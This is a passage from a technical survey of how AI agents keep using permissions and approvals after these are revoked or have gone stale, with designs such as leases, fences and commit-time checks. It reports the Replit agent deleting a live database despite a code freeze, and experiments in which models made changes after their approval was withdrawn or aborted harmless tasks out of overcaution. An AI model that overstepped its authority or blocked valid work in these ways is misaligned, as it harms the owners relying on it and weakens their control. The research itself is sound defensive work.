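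Researchers have begun to build benchmarks, such as *GateMem* (2026), for how agents govern memory shared by several people. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) reports little leakage in its tests with invented users, but warns that this doesn't justify deploying shared memory without access control. It adds that people need a way to inspect and delete what a system has learned from them.

Even after every stored copy of a note is deleted, a running agent that read it earlier still has the text in its prompt and can write it back into memory an hour later. To prevent this, the memory service would have to keep a record of what it deleted and check new writes against it, or the scaffold would have to end every session that had read the note.

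## Withdrawn permissions that keep working

When an owner removes an agent's access, the settings page usually shows the change at once, but the services the agent uses may not check those settings again for some time. Many rely on saved decisions or on access tokens, which are digital passes that a service can accept without contacting the issuer. If an owner withdraws an agent's access to customer records at 11:00, for example, the agent may still be able to read them after that.

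| Still works until | Use of the permission | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00:30 | A's requests to the file server | The server saved an earlier "yes" and reuses it for up to 30 seconds |
| 11:05 | A's requests to the sales database | The database accepts any unexpired token, and A's token lasts until 11:05 |
| 11:15 | Requests from sub-agent B | A had obtained a separate token for B, which lasts until 11:15 |
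| 02:00 the next day | An export of all customer records | A queued the job at 10:50, and the queue checked A's permission only then |

The last use comes 15 hours after the owner saw the confirmation, even though no part of the system is broken. Saved decisions and tokens let services handle requests without querying a central database for each one.

OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers, has had several faults of this type. According to GCVE's *GHSA-2PR2-HCV6-7GWV* (2026), revoking a device's token didn't disconnect a session that was already open, so the device kept its access until it next reconnected. GitLab's *GHSA-5h3f-885m-v22w* (2026) describes sessions that also stayed open after a shared token was replaced. In GitLab's *GHSA-4m3v-q747-pc6h* (2026), OpenClaw kept accepting an old token for chat commands until its next refresh. The fault in GitLab's *CVE-2026-53843*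 (2026) was worse, because a surviving session could restore access that the owner had revoked, so waiting for the old token to expire would not have helped.

### Authorization decay

A permission can also become wrong without anyone revoking it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) uses the term "authorization decay" for authority that was valid but has become stale, excessive or ambiguous. This can happen because the task is finished, the user has changed the instructions, or the data has become more sensitive.

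Token expiry solves only part of this, because whoever sets the expiry time has to guess how long the permission will be needed. If an agent gets a one-day token to file an expense report and finishes in ten minutes, it keeps a permission it no longer needs for the rest of the day. If the token expires halfway through a long job, the agent has to ask again, and the request may not explain what the job was for. A call that was acceptable as the first step of a job also may not be acceptable as the fiftieth. Surapani and colleagues therefore want systems to track the state of the task, the number of uses and the time of the last policy check, as well as the token's age.

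Researchers have paid little attention to permissions that keep working after they are withdrawn. Ding and colleagues found that only 72 of the 435 works they surveyed dealt with authority at all. They also warn that an agent may keep a permission well after the user's consent has ended, and that most systems have no way to detect this.

Some permissions exist only as sentences in an agent's memory, such as "one reviewer is enough to approve a release", so they have no token that can expire. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, two of the five memory systems tested returned both a revoked policy and its replacement. Both systems ranked the revoked policy higher in every scenario, and agents took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The agents received only the text of each policy, without its date or the mark showing it was revoked. Checking who wrote the policy wouldn't have helped,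 because the organisation had written both versions.

### Limits on time and limits on uses

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares revocation with cache coherence, a standard problem in chip design. Each core of a processor keeps its own copies of data it uses often. When one core changes a value, the other cores' copies are out of date, and the hardware has to mark them invalid. A token is similarly a copy of an earlier decision, and a revocation has to reach every copy.

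In MESI, a common coherence scheme, a copy is modified, exclusive, shared or invalid. In Parakhin's mapping, a modified permission is one the agent may pass on, an exclusive permission has only one holder, a shared permission has several, and an invalid permission is one the agent has lost. Unauthorized calls occur between sending a revocation and receiving confirmation. The analogy is weaker here because a chip's wiring guarantees that the message arrives, while a network can lose it or delay it indefinitely.

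Parakhin compares four strategies. In the table, *v* is the number of calls an agent makes per unit of time. The last column comes from a simulation of one agent that made 100 calls per tick (the simulator's unit of time) and lost its permission at the start.

| Strategy | How the agent loses access | Most calls after revocation | Calls in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | The permission service notifies every holder at once | *v* × network delay | 500 |
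| Lazy | The agent's permission is rechecked at intervals | *v* × (network delay + interval) | 2,400 |
| Lease | The token expires after a fixed time | *v* × lifetime | 6,000 |
| Use limit | The token stops working after *n* calls and needs renewal | *n* | 50 |

The network delay was five ticks (one in Parakhin's calculation for the lazy strategy), the interval 23, the lifetime 60 and the use limit 50. With a constant call rate and fixed settings, the simulation could only reproduce the formulas, so the 120-fold difference between the lease and the use limit reflects the chosen settings. At 100 calls per tick, an agent limited to 50 uses must renew its token twice per tick. A lease of half a tick would need as many renewals and also allow 50 calls. The advantage of a use limit is that the token automatically runs out sooner when an agent speeds up.

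It does the opposite for a slow agent. The next table assumes a network delay of 2 seconds, a recheck every 10 seconds, a lease of 60 seconds and a limit of 50 uses.

| Strategy | Agent making 10 calls per second | Agent making one call every 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Eager | 20 calls | At most 1 call |
| Lazy | 120 calls | At most 1 call |
| Lease | 600 calls | 2 calls |
| Use limit | 50 calls, in 5 seconds | 50 calls, over 25 minutes |

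These are worst cases, in which revocation comes just after a renewal or recheck. A limit on uses doesn't limit time, so an agent that makes one call a day could keep a revoked permission for seven weeks. A token that limits both time and uses is safer. If it lasts *T* seconds and allows *n* uses, an agent can make at most about min(*vT*, *n*) calls after revocation, and none after *T* seconds.

In another of Parakhin's scenarios, ten payment agents each acted in about half of the ticks. A use limit did little to restrain these slower agents, allowing an average of 32.3 unauthorized calls, compared with 29.9 for leases, which had only 20 ticks left when the revocation came. Eager notification did best, with 14.9. But no strategy is always best. In a third scenario, where unusual behaviour triggered the revocation, eager notification allowed 108 calls and lazy checking only 10.8.

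A single language-model agent is usually slow by these standards. If it reasons for five seconds before each call, it makes 12 calls a minute. Rates of hundreds per second are more likely when an agent runs a script or when many agents work at once. The use limit applies to each permission separately, so 1,000 agents with 50 uses each could make 50,000 calls in total. All of these limits count calls regardless of the harm each one does, and a single call may be enough to delete a database.

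### The Replit deletion

Public accounts of the deletion of a database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 don't support Parakhin's description of it as "a concrete instance of this failure class". Fortune (2025) reported that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The project was under a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent changes to live systems. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) states that the agent ignored explicit instructions, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* describes those instructions as repeated.

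None of these accounts reports that anyone had withdrawn the agent's access. Sawers (2025), in *From vibe coding to vibe planning*, explains that Replit apps used one database for both development and live customer data, so the access the agent needed for its ordinary work also covered the live records. The agent disregarded an instruction while its permission was still in force, so faster revocation would have made no difference.

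Replit's response fits this explanation. According to Fortune, its chief executive announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better recovery tools and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separate databases and a planning mode take away the agent's ability to change live data, instead of relying on it to obey. If Replit had enforced the freeze by withdrawing the agent's write access, any delay in revoking it would have mattered, but probably only for the first few seconds or minutes of the freeze.

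### Permissions passed from agent to agent

An agent often gives part of its authority to sub-agents, which may pass it on. Revoking the first agent's token doesn't necessarily affect theirs. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) considers a related case, in which a sub-agent's token is still valid but the agent or person above it is no longer trustworthy. A system that checks only the sub-agent's own token would still accept it.

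As a partial remedy, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) requires a sub-agent's permission to end no later than its parent's. This rule handles expiry but not early revocation, so the design also records the longest acceptable revocation delay for each delegation. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes another approach, called Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, in which a parent must regularly send proof that it is active or its sub-agents lose their authority. This limits the "zombie window" in which they can go on working. If each level receives signals only from the one directly above, though, the delays can add up. With signals every 30 seconds, the bottom of a three-level chain might take 90 seconds to stop.

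Cutting off everything below a revoked agent can also go too far, because a sub-agent may have received the same permission from someone else. *VERA* (2026), a design for agents that work across several organisations, revokes one link in the chain and lets any agent continue if it still has another valid source of authority. It has to consider simultaneous revocations together. If two managers gave an agent the same permission and both withdraw it at once, software that assessed each withdrawal separately would treat the other grant as still valid and wrongly let the agent continue.

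### What the permission system has to remember

To make these decisions, a system needs to know where each permission came from as well as who has access now. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules a data export before the organisation revokes its manager's permission. The export must stop if the agent's right to export came only from the manager, but it may go ahead if the organisation had also granted the agent that right directly. The list of current permissions before the revocation is the same in both cases, so the system can't tell from that list whether the export should continue.

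Recording where each agent got a permission takes more memory. Suppose there are *N* agents and one permission. If nobody can revoke it, one bit per agent is enough to record who has it. With revocation, the system also has to record each agent's sources, which could include the owner and any of the other *N* − 1 agents. That makes *N*² possible grants, and recording which of them exist can take *N*² bits. For 1,000 agents, the requirement rises from 1,000 bits to a million, or 125 kilobytes, which is trivial for a database but a lot for a summary in a model's prompt. Allowing each agent only one source would save memory, but an agent could then have no backup when its source lost access.

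Choi and colleagues tested models on pairs of cases that had the same current permissions and the same later revocation but opposite correct answers. A model scored only if it got both cases right. Given short summaries of past events, three of four open models solved none of the 16 pairs and the fourth solved two. When the permission service also supplied the correct decision, the models each solved 15 or 16 pairs, which shows only that they could follow an answer they were given.

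A test of GPT-5.6 gives better evidence about the cause. The model solved 30 of 32 pairs of cases from the full history but none from summaries. The summaries left out the fact that decided the answer, so they were identical for both cases in each pair, and no model could have solved a pair from them. The same kind of omission could happen when a scaffold condenses a long conversation.

Models also struggled to keep the record themselves. Two models updated their own notes as permissions changed, with enough space for an exact record. Using these notes, they solved 57 and 61 of 96 pairs, compared with 94 and 88 when they received the exact record. Some notes were missing a grant that other grants depended on, and sometimes a model gave a wrong answer from notes that were good enough.

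A separate gate that checks a trusted record of grants can stop these mistakes from taking effect. In 128 test cases without an enforced gate, one model attempted eight unauthorized actions, and all eight took effect. In a second run with the gate, the model again attempted eight, but none took effect. The gate didn't improve the model's decisions, and it needs the full record of grants. Choi and colleagues did not establish whether the gate stays safe when that record is out of date.

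### When a revocation is complete

Work that started before a permission was withdrawn can continue even if the system's record of permissions is perfect. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an operator who cancels a task, receives a success message, revokes the task's token and sees its program exit. But a queue elsewhere has already accepted a message from the task, and a worker there can still act on it. A reply to a cancellation request may mean only that the service will try to cancel the task. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that runs in widely used agent frameworks could still have effects after being cancelled or timing out.

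Zhu and Wang define a stricter standard, root-scoped quiescence. The root is the original grant from which an agent's other rights derive. Revoking it is complete only when nothing that depends on it can cause a new effect on a protected system. Several conditions must hold:

- The permission service has retired the grant, so nobody can issue new rights under it.
- Every service that can carry out an effect has a "fence", a rule that refuses anything relying on the retired grant. The fence applies at the commit point, the last moment at which the service can still withhold the effect.
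- Every remaining token, task, timer, queued message and reservation has ended or has moved to another valid grant.
- Every relevant action that a service accepted before its fence was in place has a receipt.
- Every message between services has a recorded outcome. Otherwise, two services could both report that they have no work left while a message is still travelling between them.

The verdict is quiescent, not quiescent or indeterminate. If a service doesn't supply the necessary evidence, the verdict stays indeterminate however long the operator waits. Some programs may still be running when the verdict is quiescent. For example, a worker that serves two customers may continue for the second after the first withdraws its grant, as long as the system records that the work now relies on the second customer's grant alone. Quiescence doesn't undo anything that took effect before the fences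 were in place.

Zhu and Wang tested a working version in 17 cases. In the central comparison, a worker scheduled an action before anyone tried to stop it. Neither cancelling the task nor retiring the grant without a fence prevented the action. When the system retired the grant and installed a fence, it rejected the action. It also rejected the action after a restart, and when the attempt came from a program that had loaded the old permissions before the revocation. All 17 cases ended as expected, and a separately written checker rejected all 44 records that the experimenters had altered to conceal an error.

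These tests ran on one local bench, with no outside services. They support the logic of the protocol but don't show that email providers, banks or cloud companies would supply the fences and receipts it needs. Many agents use services that offer only a cancel button and a status message. For those services the verdict would usually be indeterminate, though that may still be more useful to an operator than a false confirmation.

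### What frequent rechecking costs

Checking permissions more often would shorten all these delays. Parakhin estimates that renewing a token every 50 calls adds 2% overhead, and every ten calls 10%. The relative overhead depends on how long the agent's steps take. If a check takes 20 milliseconds, checking every call adds 0.4% to the running time of an agent that reasons for five seconds per step, but triples that of a script whose calls take 10 milliseconds each. Speed is therefore a weak argument against checking every call for most language-model agents. Even with a check on every call, a permission can change between the check and the action unless the service performs both in one step.

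Outages are a bigger problem. If the permission service is down, other services can refuse every request, which stops all agents, or accept them, which lets revoked permissions work. Leases and use limits let agents work for a while without contacting the permission service, but a revocation may not reach them during that time. Amazon's engineers took about two and a half hours to restore the address records in the October 2025 outage. A lease long enough to cover that would also let a revoked permission work for up to that long.

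Eager notification delivers most revocations quickly, but Parakhin points out that a single offline agent can make the process hang or keep its access. If notification is combined with a lease, online agents lose access within seconds and the rest lose it by the time the lease expires.

Rechecking is more burdensome when it involves a person. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) contrasts two common extremes, access that lasts a whole session without being reconsidered and confirmation of every action. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many requests cause fatigue and lead people to choose broad options such as "remember my approval". An approval remembered this way may never lapse, even though the requests were meant to keep permissions current.

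They suggest matching the check to the risk. An agent could read low-risk data with a narrowly scoped token and a log of its actions. Medium-risk operations would need an automatic check by the service that holds the data. Payments, deletions, external messages and changes to permissions would need fresh approval from the owner. Only these approvals need a person's attention, so the automatic checks can run as often as the permission service can handle.

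## Approvals given before the action they authorize

An owner's approval of a payment or deletion can go out of date, just as a token can, because the agent may act minutes or hours later. By then the owner may have changed their mind, or the contents of the file they agreed to delete may have changed. Some approvals are also faulty from the start because they don't specify precisely what the owner agreed to.

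Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 published security advisories about approvals in agent products. Thirteen concern OpenClaw, two concern Claude Code and two concern the code editor Cursor. The vendors have fixed all of them. In five, something changed after the approval:

- According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), once a user had approved a tool server in Cursor, the editor didn't ask again if someone changed the command that the server ran.
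- GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026) describes OpenClaw approvals that covered the command to run a script but not the script's contents, which could still change.
- Two other OpenClaw approvals named a program or a folder, and the name later led to a different one, as in the Unix file race.
- OpenClaw ran a queued action even though the operator had tightened the policy since the approval.

In the other twelve cases, the approval never covered what the agent ran. In one, the approval prompt left out part of the command. In another, an approval for one computer let the action run on a different one. These twelve cases aren't races, because they would have gone wrong however quickly the agent acted. The vendors labelled four of the five cases where something changed after approval as time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) faults, and none of the twelve.

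The two groups need different fixes. If something changes after an approval, the software has to check again when it executes the action. Checking again doesn't help if the approval was too vague, because it was never withdrawn and nothing it mentions has changed. Seven of the 17 fixes made the product record more detail with each approval or show the approver more of the request.

The advisories don't show how common either group is. Most concern a single product, and Santos-Grueiro excluded several related kinds of failure, such as agents forging an approval or acting without one. The sorting also involved some judgement. An AI agent that separately applied the same inclusion rules agreed on 18 of 21 candidate advisories.

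Conventional software has had the same problem. The developers of Jenkins, a widely used tool for building and testing software, reported that people could rerun an old build after an administrator had revoked approval of its script (Jenkins, 2024). Scripts that had never been approved stayed blocked.

### Between the approval and the action

Many agent products ask for approval in the middle of a task. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production systems relied on such approvals. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* documentation page describes how one widely used toolkit handles them. When the model proposes a sensitive action, the software pauses and saves the agent's state. The agent resumes after a person approves, edits or rejects the action, which might take seconds or days.

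When the agent resumes, LangChain runs the approved action without checking whether the approval still stands or the facts behind it have changed. Santos-Grueiro found the same behavior in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Two other products check more, but each check handles only one kind of change. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents looks up the decision when it runs the call, and ties the decision to that call and its arguments. Claude Code's file tools, according to its documentation, confirm that a path still leads to the approved location when they open the file.

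LangChain warns that its software can run an action that a reviewer rejected. Developers can write a rule for which actions need review, and the software applies this rule again when the agent resumes after the pause for review. If the rule no longer calls for review, the action runs despite the rejection. The rule therefore must not depend on anything that could change during the pause. In a 2026 study of open-source agent frameworks, Khan found that approval pauses did not always hold back other actions running at the same time.

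If a user of Claude Code approves a shell command and chooses not to be asked again, this standing approval usually applies to all future sessions in that repository. Approval to edit files ends with the session. If the user changes a permission rule while the agent is working, the change takes effect at the agent's next tool call. In older versions, it took effect only after the agent finished its turn, which could include many more calls.

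*Approve What, Exactly?* proposes two conditions that an approval must meet to provide protection. A compromised agent must be unable to produce it, and it must apply only to the exact action that runs. A one-time code sent to the owner's phone may meet the first condition but fails the second, since the same code could approve any action. Even an approval that meets both conditions can go out of date. Surapani and colleagues therefore argue that systems should check an agent's authority at each tool call instead of relying on broad trust granted at the start. They list enforcing authority at the time of the call as one of the field's main unsolved problems.

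### One complete justification

Santos-Grueiro proposes a rule called commit-time authorization, which requires at least one complete justification for the exact change to be valid when a service is about to make that change final. A justification for a change, such as an agent changing the status of support ticket 42, has up to five parts.

| Part | What the service must establish |
|---|---|
| Grant | Someone with the right to do so approved this exact change, and the approval still stands |
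| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold, such as the version of the ticket that the approver saw |
| Dependencies | Any steps that had to come first have finished |
| Binding | The request has the approved target, operation and content |
| Eligibility | The task that made the request is still active |

The grant and the binding are always required, and the policy for each kind of change determines which of the others apply. Different services often hold these facts. An approval service records whether an approval still stands, the ticket service records the current version, and the scaffold tracks whether someone has cancelled the task. A check on the ticket alone would miss a revoked approval, because revoking an approval doesn't change the ticket.

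Confirming each fact separately isn't enough. In Santos-Grueiro's example, someone gives approval 3 when ticket 42 is at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8. Someone gives approval 4 for the new version and later revokes it, but nobody revokes approval 3.

| | Does the approval still stand? | Is the ticket still at the approved version? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, it was given for version 7 |
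| Approval 4 | No | Yes, it was given for version 8 |
| Each fact checked separately | Yes, because of approval 3 | Yes, because of approval 4 |

Software that checks separately for a standing approval and a current version finds both and allows the change. Every fact it used was genuine and up to date, but no standing approval covers the ticket at version 8.

The difference lies in the order of two logical conditions. Let *C* be the set of available justifications. Commit-time authorization requires

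∃*J* ∈ *C* such that, for every required part *i*, part *i* of *J* is valid.

The faulty check requires only that

for every required part *i*, ∃*J* ∈ *C* such that part *i* of *J* is valid.

In the second version, *J* can be a different justification for each part. Commit-time authorization prevents this by requiring each signed fact to include the justification it belongs to, and the service rejects any change that relies on facts from more than one justification. If someone restored approval 4, the service would accept the change, because approval 4 would then be complete on its own.

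Because one complete justification is enough, a change can still go ahead when one approval lapses and another remains valid, as in VERA.

So far, mixed approvals of this kind have appeared only in constructed tests, and none of the 17 advisories involves one. But the mistake would be easy to make in a system where separate services perform separate checks, and each service's own log would look correct.

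### Agents that lose their approval during a task

Santos-Grueiro tested how five models behave when their authority changes partway through a task. Three were commercial models (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5), and two were open models (Gemma 4 31B and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B).

In one experiment, Santos-Grueiro took three tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from a simulated shop customer, and added a rule that the agent needed current permission to change the customer's account. In the late-revocation runs, the software withdrew this permission immediately before the agent's first change. Four of the five models made the unauthorized change in all three of their runs. The fifth, Qwen, rarely completed the tasks but made the unauthorized change once. The benchmark's official scorer gave full credit to every run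 with an unauthorized change, because it checks only the contents of the shop's database.

The agents had no chance to learn about such a late revocation, so the experiment exposes a weakness in the scoring more than in the models. When a status query told a model that its permission had gone, the model always held back. (Qwen never made such a query.)

A larger study gave the agents more opportunity to notice that an approval was no longer valid. It used 18 invented tasks on local test services, each requiring the agent to read some information, prepare a change and then make it. The instructions allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. In most runs, after the preparation step, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The agent then received no signal, a factual notice along with the result of its preparation, or only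 a tool for checking the current status.

The table shows how often each model completed the task with an unauthorized change, out of 36 runs unless it gives another total.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool available | Runs that used the status tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
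| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's safeguards against cyber misuse blocked some requests. The blocked requests were concentrated in certain tasks, so Fable's remaining runs aren't a fair sample of all 18.

A notice almost eliminated unauthorized completions for the three commercial models. The status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol nearly as much, because the model checked the status in 34 of 36 runs. Sonnet checked in only 12, and its unauthorized completions fell only from 30 to 22. Sonnet obeyed the rule every time it was notified of a change, so it seems to have understood the rule but seldom checked for changes on its own.

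Timing partly explains Qwen's result with notices. In 12 of its 15 unauthorized completions, Qwen sent the final change in the same step as the preparation, before any notice could arrive and affect its decision.

In 22 of each model's 36 runs without a signal, none of the agent's tools could have revealed the change, so completing the task was bound to be unauthorized. In the other 14, the agent could have discovered the change by rereading the information. GPT-5.6 Sol still made an unauthorized change in eight of those 14, Sonnet in nine, Qwen in 11 and Gemma in 13.

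Each task ran only once in each condition, and models can act differently from one run to the next. To reduce the effect of chance, Santos-Grueiro compared pairs of runs in which a model had given identical responses up to the change. Notices cut Sonnet's unauthorized completions from 29 to 0 in 34 such pairs, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 17 to 0 in 20.

Models can also be too cautious. In a separate study, each model received the software's verdict on whether a record was still valid, then had to commit or abort without checking again. Qwen committed 207 of 215 records marked invalid. GPT-5.6 Sol committed only four, but it also aborted on all 54 harmless records. Gemma and Sonnet committed no invalid records, but aborted on more than half of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemma and Sonnet would all have scored well on an evaluation that counted only unauthorized changes.

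### What agents do after a refusal

In the OpenHands experiment, agents had to fix one of two old bugs in a widely used Python library, test the fix and publish it. Publishing to the live version and publishing to a staging version, where developers try out changes, required separate approvals. In some runs, the owner silently withdrew the approval for the live version after the agent had read it.

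When the publishing step checked only that the code was based on the right version, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published all 12 releases whose approval had been revoked. The code in all 12 passed its tests, so a reviewer judging only its quality would have found nothing wrong. When the publishing step also checked the approval, it blocked every release whose approval had been revoked and allowed all 12 whose approval was still valid.

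Those outcomes follow almost automatically from whether the check was there, so the agents' reactions to a refusal are more informative. In 11 of 12 runs they published to staging instead, and in the other they stopped. The release instructions named staging as the fallback, so this doesn't show that agents would find a safe alternative by themselves. None of the agents had checked the status of its approval before first trying to publish. Gemma and Qwen rarely reached the publishing step in any version of the experiment, usually because they ran out of steps.

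In the 18-task study, each model had 108 runs in which the service refused unauthorized changes. In 42 of these, the agent could still finish legitimately, for example by rereading a changed fact or waiting for an unfinished step. The right response in the other 66 was to stop. GPT-5.6 Sol finished legitimately in 30 of the 42, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in nine. Fable did so in all 29 that its provider's safeguards didn't interrupt.

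### Checking as the change takes effect

Even a model that always obeys notices can't react to a revocation that comes after its last step. In a test with LangChain, the owner's approval became invalid while the agent was paused, and LangChain then carried out the action without giving the agent a turn to reconsider. All 28 changes in 23 runs went through without authority. An added check blocked all 28 in matching runs.

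An agent's own work can also invalidate an approval. In one test, each model proposed two changes to the same ticket in a single message, and the approver accepted both when the ticket was at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the second approval was out of date. LangChain alone applied the second change for all five models, while the added check blocked it. Blocking the change might be unnecessary if the approver had considered the two together, but it would be important if the approver had assumed that the first might not go ahead.

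To close the gap between approval and action, the service has to check the approval and make the change in one atomic step. Santos-Grueiro's CommitGate software gathers the facts from the services that own them and selects one complete justification. The service that makes the change then rechecks that justification as part of the write. In tests on three systems, this atomic check stopped all 12 unauthorized changes, while separate rechecks just before the write stopped three. Both methods allowed every authorized change.

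A service that makes all the checks itself is just as safe without CommitGate. CommitGate's advantages are that the same software can serve several kinds of services and can report which part of a justification is missing.

The atomic check is harder when one service holds the approval and another holds the ticket. The ticket service can check whether the approval still stands, but the owner may revoke it between the check and the write. Santos-Grueiro compared several defences in 300 runs. The agents only copied a prepared request, so these runs tested the defences, not the models.

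| Defence | Approval invalid before the checks | Owner revokes it after the checks | Another valid approval exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Change goes through | Change goes through | Allowed |
| Check of the ticket's version | Change goes through | Change goes through | Allowed |
| Separate recheck of both services | Stopped | Change goes through | Allowed |
| Single-use reservation | Stopped | Stopped | Allowed |

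### Single-use reservations across services

A reservation is a short-lived pass from the approval service to the ticket service. The approval service checks the justification, then issues a pass for one exact change to one version of the ticket, with an expiry time and a unique number. The ticket service accepts the pass and makes the change in one atomic step, and it records the number so that nobody can use the pass again.

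In the table, the owner revoked the approval before the approval service issued a pass, so the service refused to issue one. A revocation after the service issues a pass comes too late. In one scripted case, the approval service issued a pass at tick 10 that expired at tick 12, and the owner revoked the approval at tick 11. The ticket service would still have accepted the pass at tick 12.

The delay has a limit, provided the two services' clocks roughly agree. Let the pass last for a time τ, and let each clock be within ε of the true time. If the approval service's clock shows *t* when it issues the pass, the true time is at least *t* − ε. The ticket service accepts the pass until its own clock shows *t* + τ, when the true time is at most *t* + τ + ε. The pass can therefore work for at most

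(*t* + τ + ε) − (*t* − ε) = τ + 2ε.

A pass that is valid for one second can still work for up to 1.002 seconds after the approval is revoked, if each service's clock is within a millisecond of the true time. To make revocation immediate, the approval service would have to be able to cancel passes it had already issued, or it and the service that accepts the passes would have to commit the revocation together.

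*CONTINUITY* (2026), a rival design, checks for revocation again at the final step, so it would refuse the change in this situation. But when Santos-Grueiro ran its published code, it accepted a permit for version 7 of a ticket that was already at version 8. Commit-time authorization refuses such a permit, whereas *CONTINUITY* leaves the version check to the application.

Two other designs use single-use permissions. In *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), the software turns an approval into a right to perform one action in the state that the approver saw. Once that right has been used, a retry or a competing worker can't use it again. *HGC* (2026) separates approving a request from sending it. The software checks authority again just before sending, permanently uses up the right, and only then sends the request. If it crashes after using up the right but before sending, the request might never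 go out, but for a payment that is usually better than sending it twice.

Reservations add little delay compared with a model's reasoning. The whole process, from checking the justification to making the change, typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds. CommitGate itself added less than a millisecond on average, but Santos-Grueiro measured this against simpler software that issued the same reservations, not against a system without checks.

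A pass that expires too soon blocks legitimate changes. When 16 workers on one machine changed different items at once, 95.5% of changes succeeded with passes that lasted 100 milliseconds, and almost all did at 300 milliseconds. In an earlier set-up, where one program handled all 16 workers, using a pass typically took 342 milliseconds, and almost no changes succeeded with 100-millisecond passes. Longer passes would have helped there, but they also allow changes to go through for longer after an approval is revoked.

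These passes can't help when the workers all try to change the same item. In each batch of 16, one change succeeded and gave the item a new version, which made the other 15 passes useless.

### What the proofs assume

Santos-Grueiro proved the main guarantees in the proof-checking language Lean. In the model, every change that passes the final check has a complete, valid justification at that moment, and a reservation works only once and only for the exact change it names. The proofs depend on several conditions:

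- The policy lists every fact that the approval depends on.
- The services that sign those facts are honest and never give two justifications the same identifier.
- Every protected change goes through the check, so there is no other route to the data.
- The check and the change happen in one atomic step.

Further proofs show what goes wrong without some of these conditions. For example, if a policy leaves out a relevant fact, a forbidden change can pass a check that works correctly. The proofs cover a mathematical model of the system, so they don't show that the actual programs match the model or recover correctly after a crash. Neither of the two test systems that used reservations fully met the condition on honest signing, so the guarantee that an approval was given for the ticket's current version doesn't apply to them.

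In practice, a complete policy may be the hardest condition to meet. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) tested a similar final check, which stopped all 4,403 invalid changes and allowed all 5,899 valid ones in Shu's own experiment. On a set of 2,560 attacks created for *CONTINUITY*, the same check let 25% of the invalid changes through. Many of those attacks involved facts that Shu's policy didn't cover, such as where a piece of data had come from. *CONTINUITY* itself let none through, but it was designed with those facts in mind.

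An approval policy can also be too broad. Santos-Grueiro's LangChain tests tied each approval to the whole ticket, so changing a field the agent had never read caused three or four unnecessary refusals for each model. In another test, approvals that depended on a counter for the entire service failed in all nine cases after an unrelated change, while approvals tied only to the relevant facts worked in all nine. Zheng and colleagues' database tests showed the same trade-off between narrow and broad rules.

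It is also difficult to ensure that every change goes through the check. A company can enforce this for its own database, but for emails and payments it depends on outside providers, as it does for Zhu and Wang's fences. For emails and other messages, the check must also happen before anything leaves the system.

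## Locks, version checks and separate copies

A check at the commit point can refuse an outdated write, but by then the agent has done the work and may have to redo it. Coordination methods are meant to prevent agents' writes from colliding or to make collisions easy to repair. Database engineers developed most of these methods for brief transactions, and some become inefficient when agents reason for a long time.

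| Method | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | All races between agents | Changes by people and outside programs | Extra agents save no time |
| Lock | Changes to anything an agent has locked | Deadlock, and agents that ignore the lock | Waiting |
| Lease (a lock that expires) | A crashed agent blocking others indefinitely | Late writes from an agent whose lease has expired | Some leases expire too early |
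| Version check with retry | Lost updates | Changes to other items that the agent read | Repeated work |
| Snapshot | Reads that mix old and new values | Write skew and outdated permissions | Storing old versions |
| Separate branches | Interference until the merge | Conflicts in meaning, and anything outside the branch | Merging and testing |
| Automatic merging | Lost edits, and copies that never agree | Conflicts in meaning, and rules that span several items | It suits only some kinds of data |

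### One agent at a time

Running agents one after another is safe but slow. Yang and colleagues cite MegaAgent, a system that finished a job in 800 seconds when groups of agents worked in parallel and in 4,505 seconds when they didn't.

A team can recover some of that time by running only dependent tasks in sequence. CodeR, a coding system, uses a graph that shows which tasks must finish before others start. It resolved 22% of its test problems with the graph and 10% without it. The graph also gives the agents a plan, so the ordering may not explain the whole difference.

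In *AI agent collisions*, Hall (2026) suggests having one agent write while several others only investigate and criticise. The read-only agents can't overwrite anything, but the writer may still act on an outdated report.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated four situations in which users shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Conflicting wishes probably explain part of this, but one of the fixes concerned timing. Software that stopped agents from placing a group order until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than rerunning the orders did.

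### Locks and leases

A lock gives one agent exclusive use of an item until the agent releases it. In the notes-file example, a lock would have made agent B wait to read the file until A had saved it, so A's warning would have survived.

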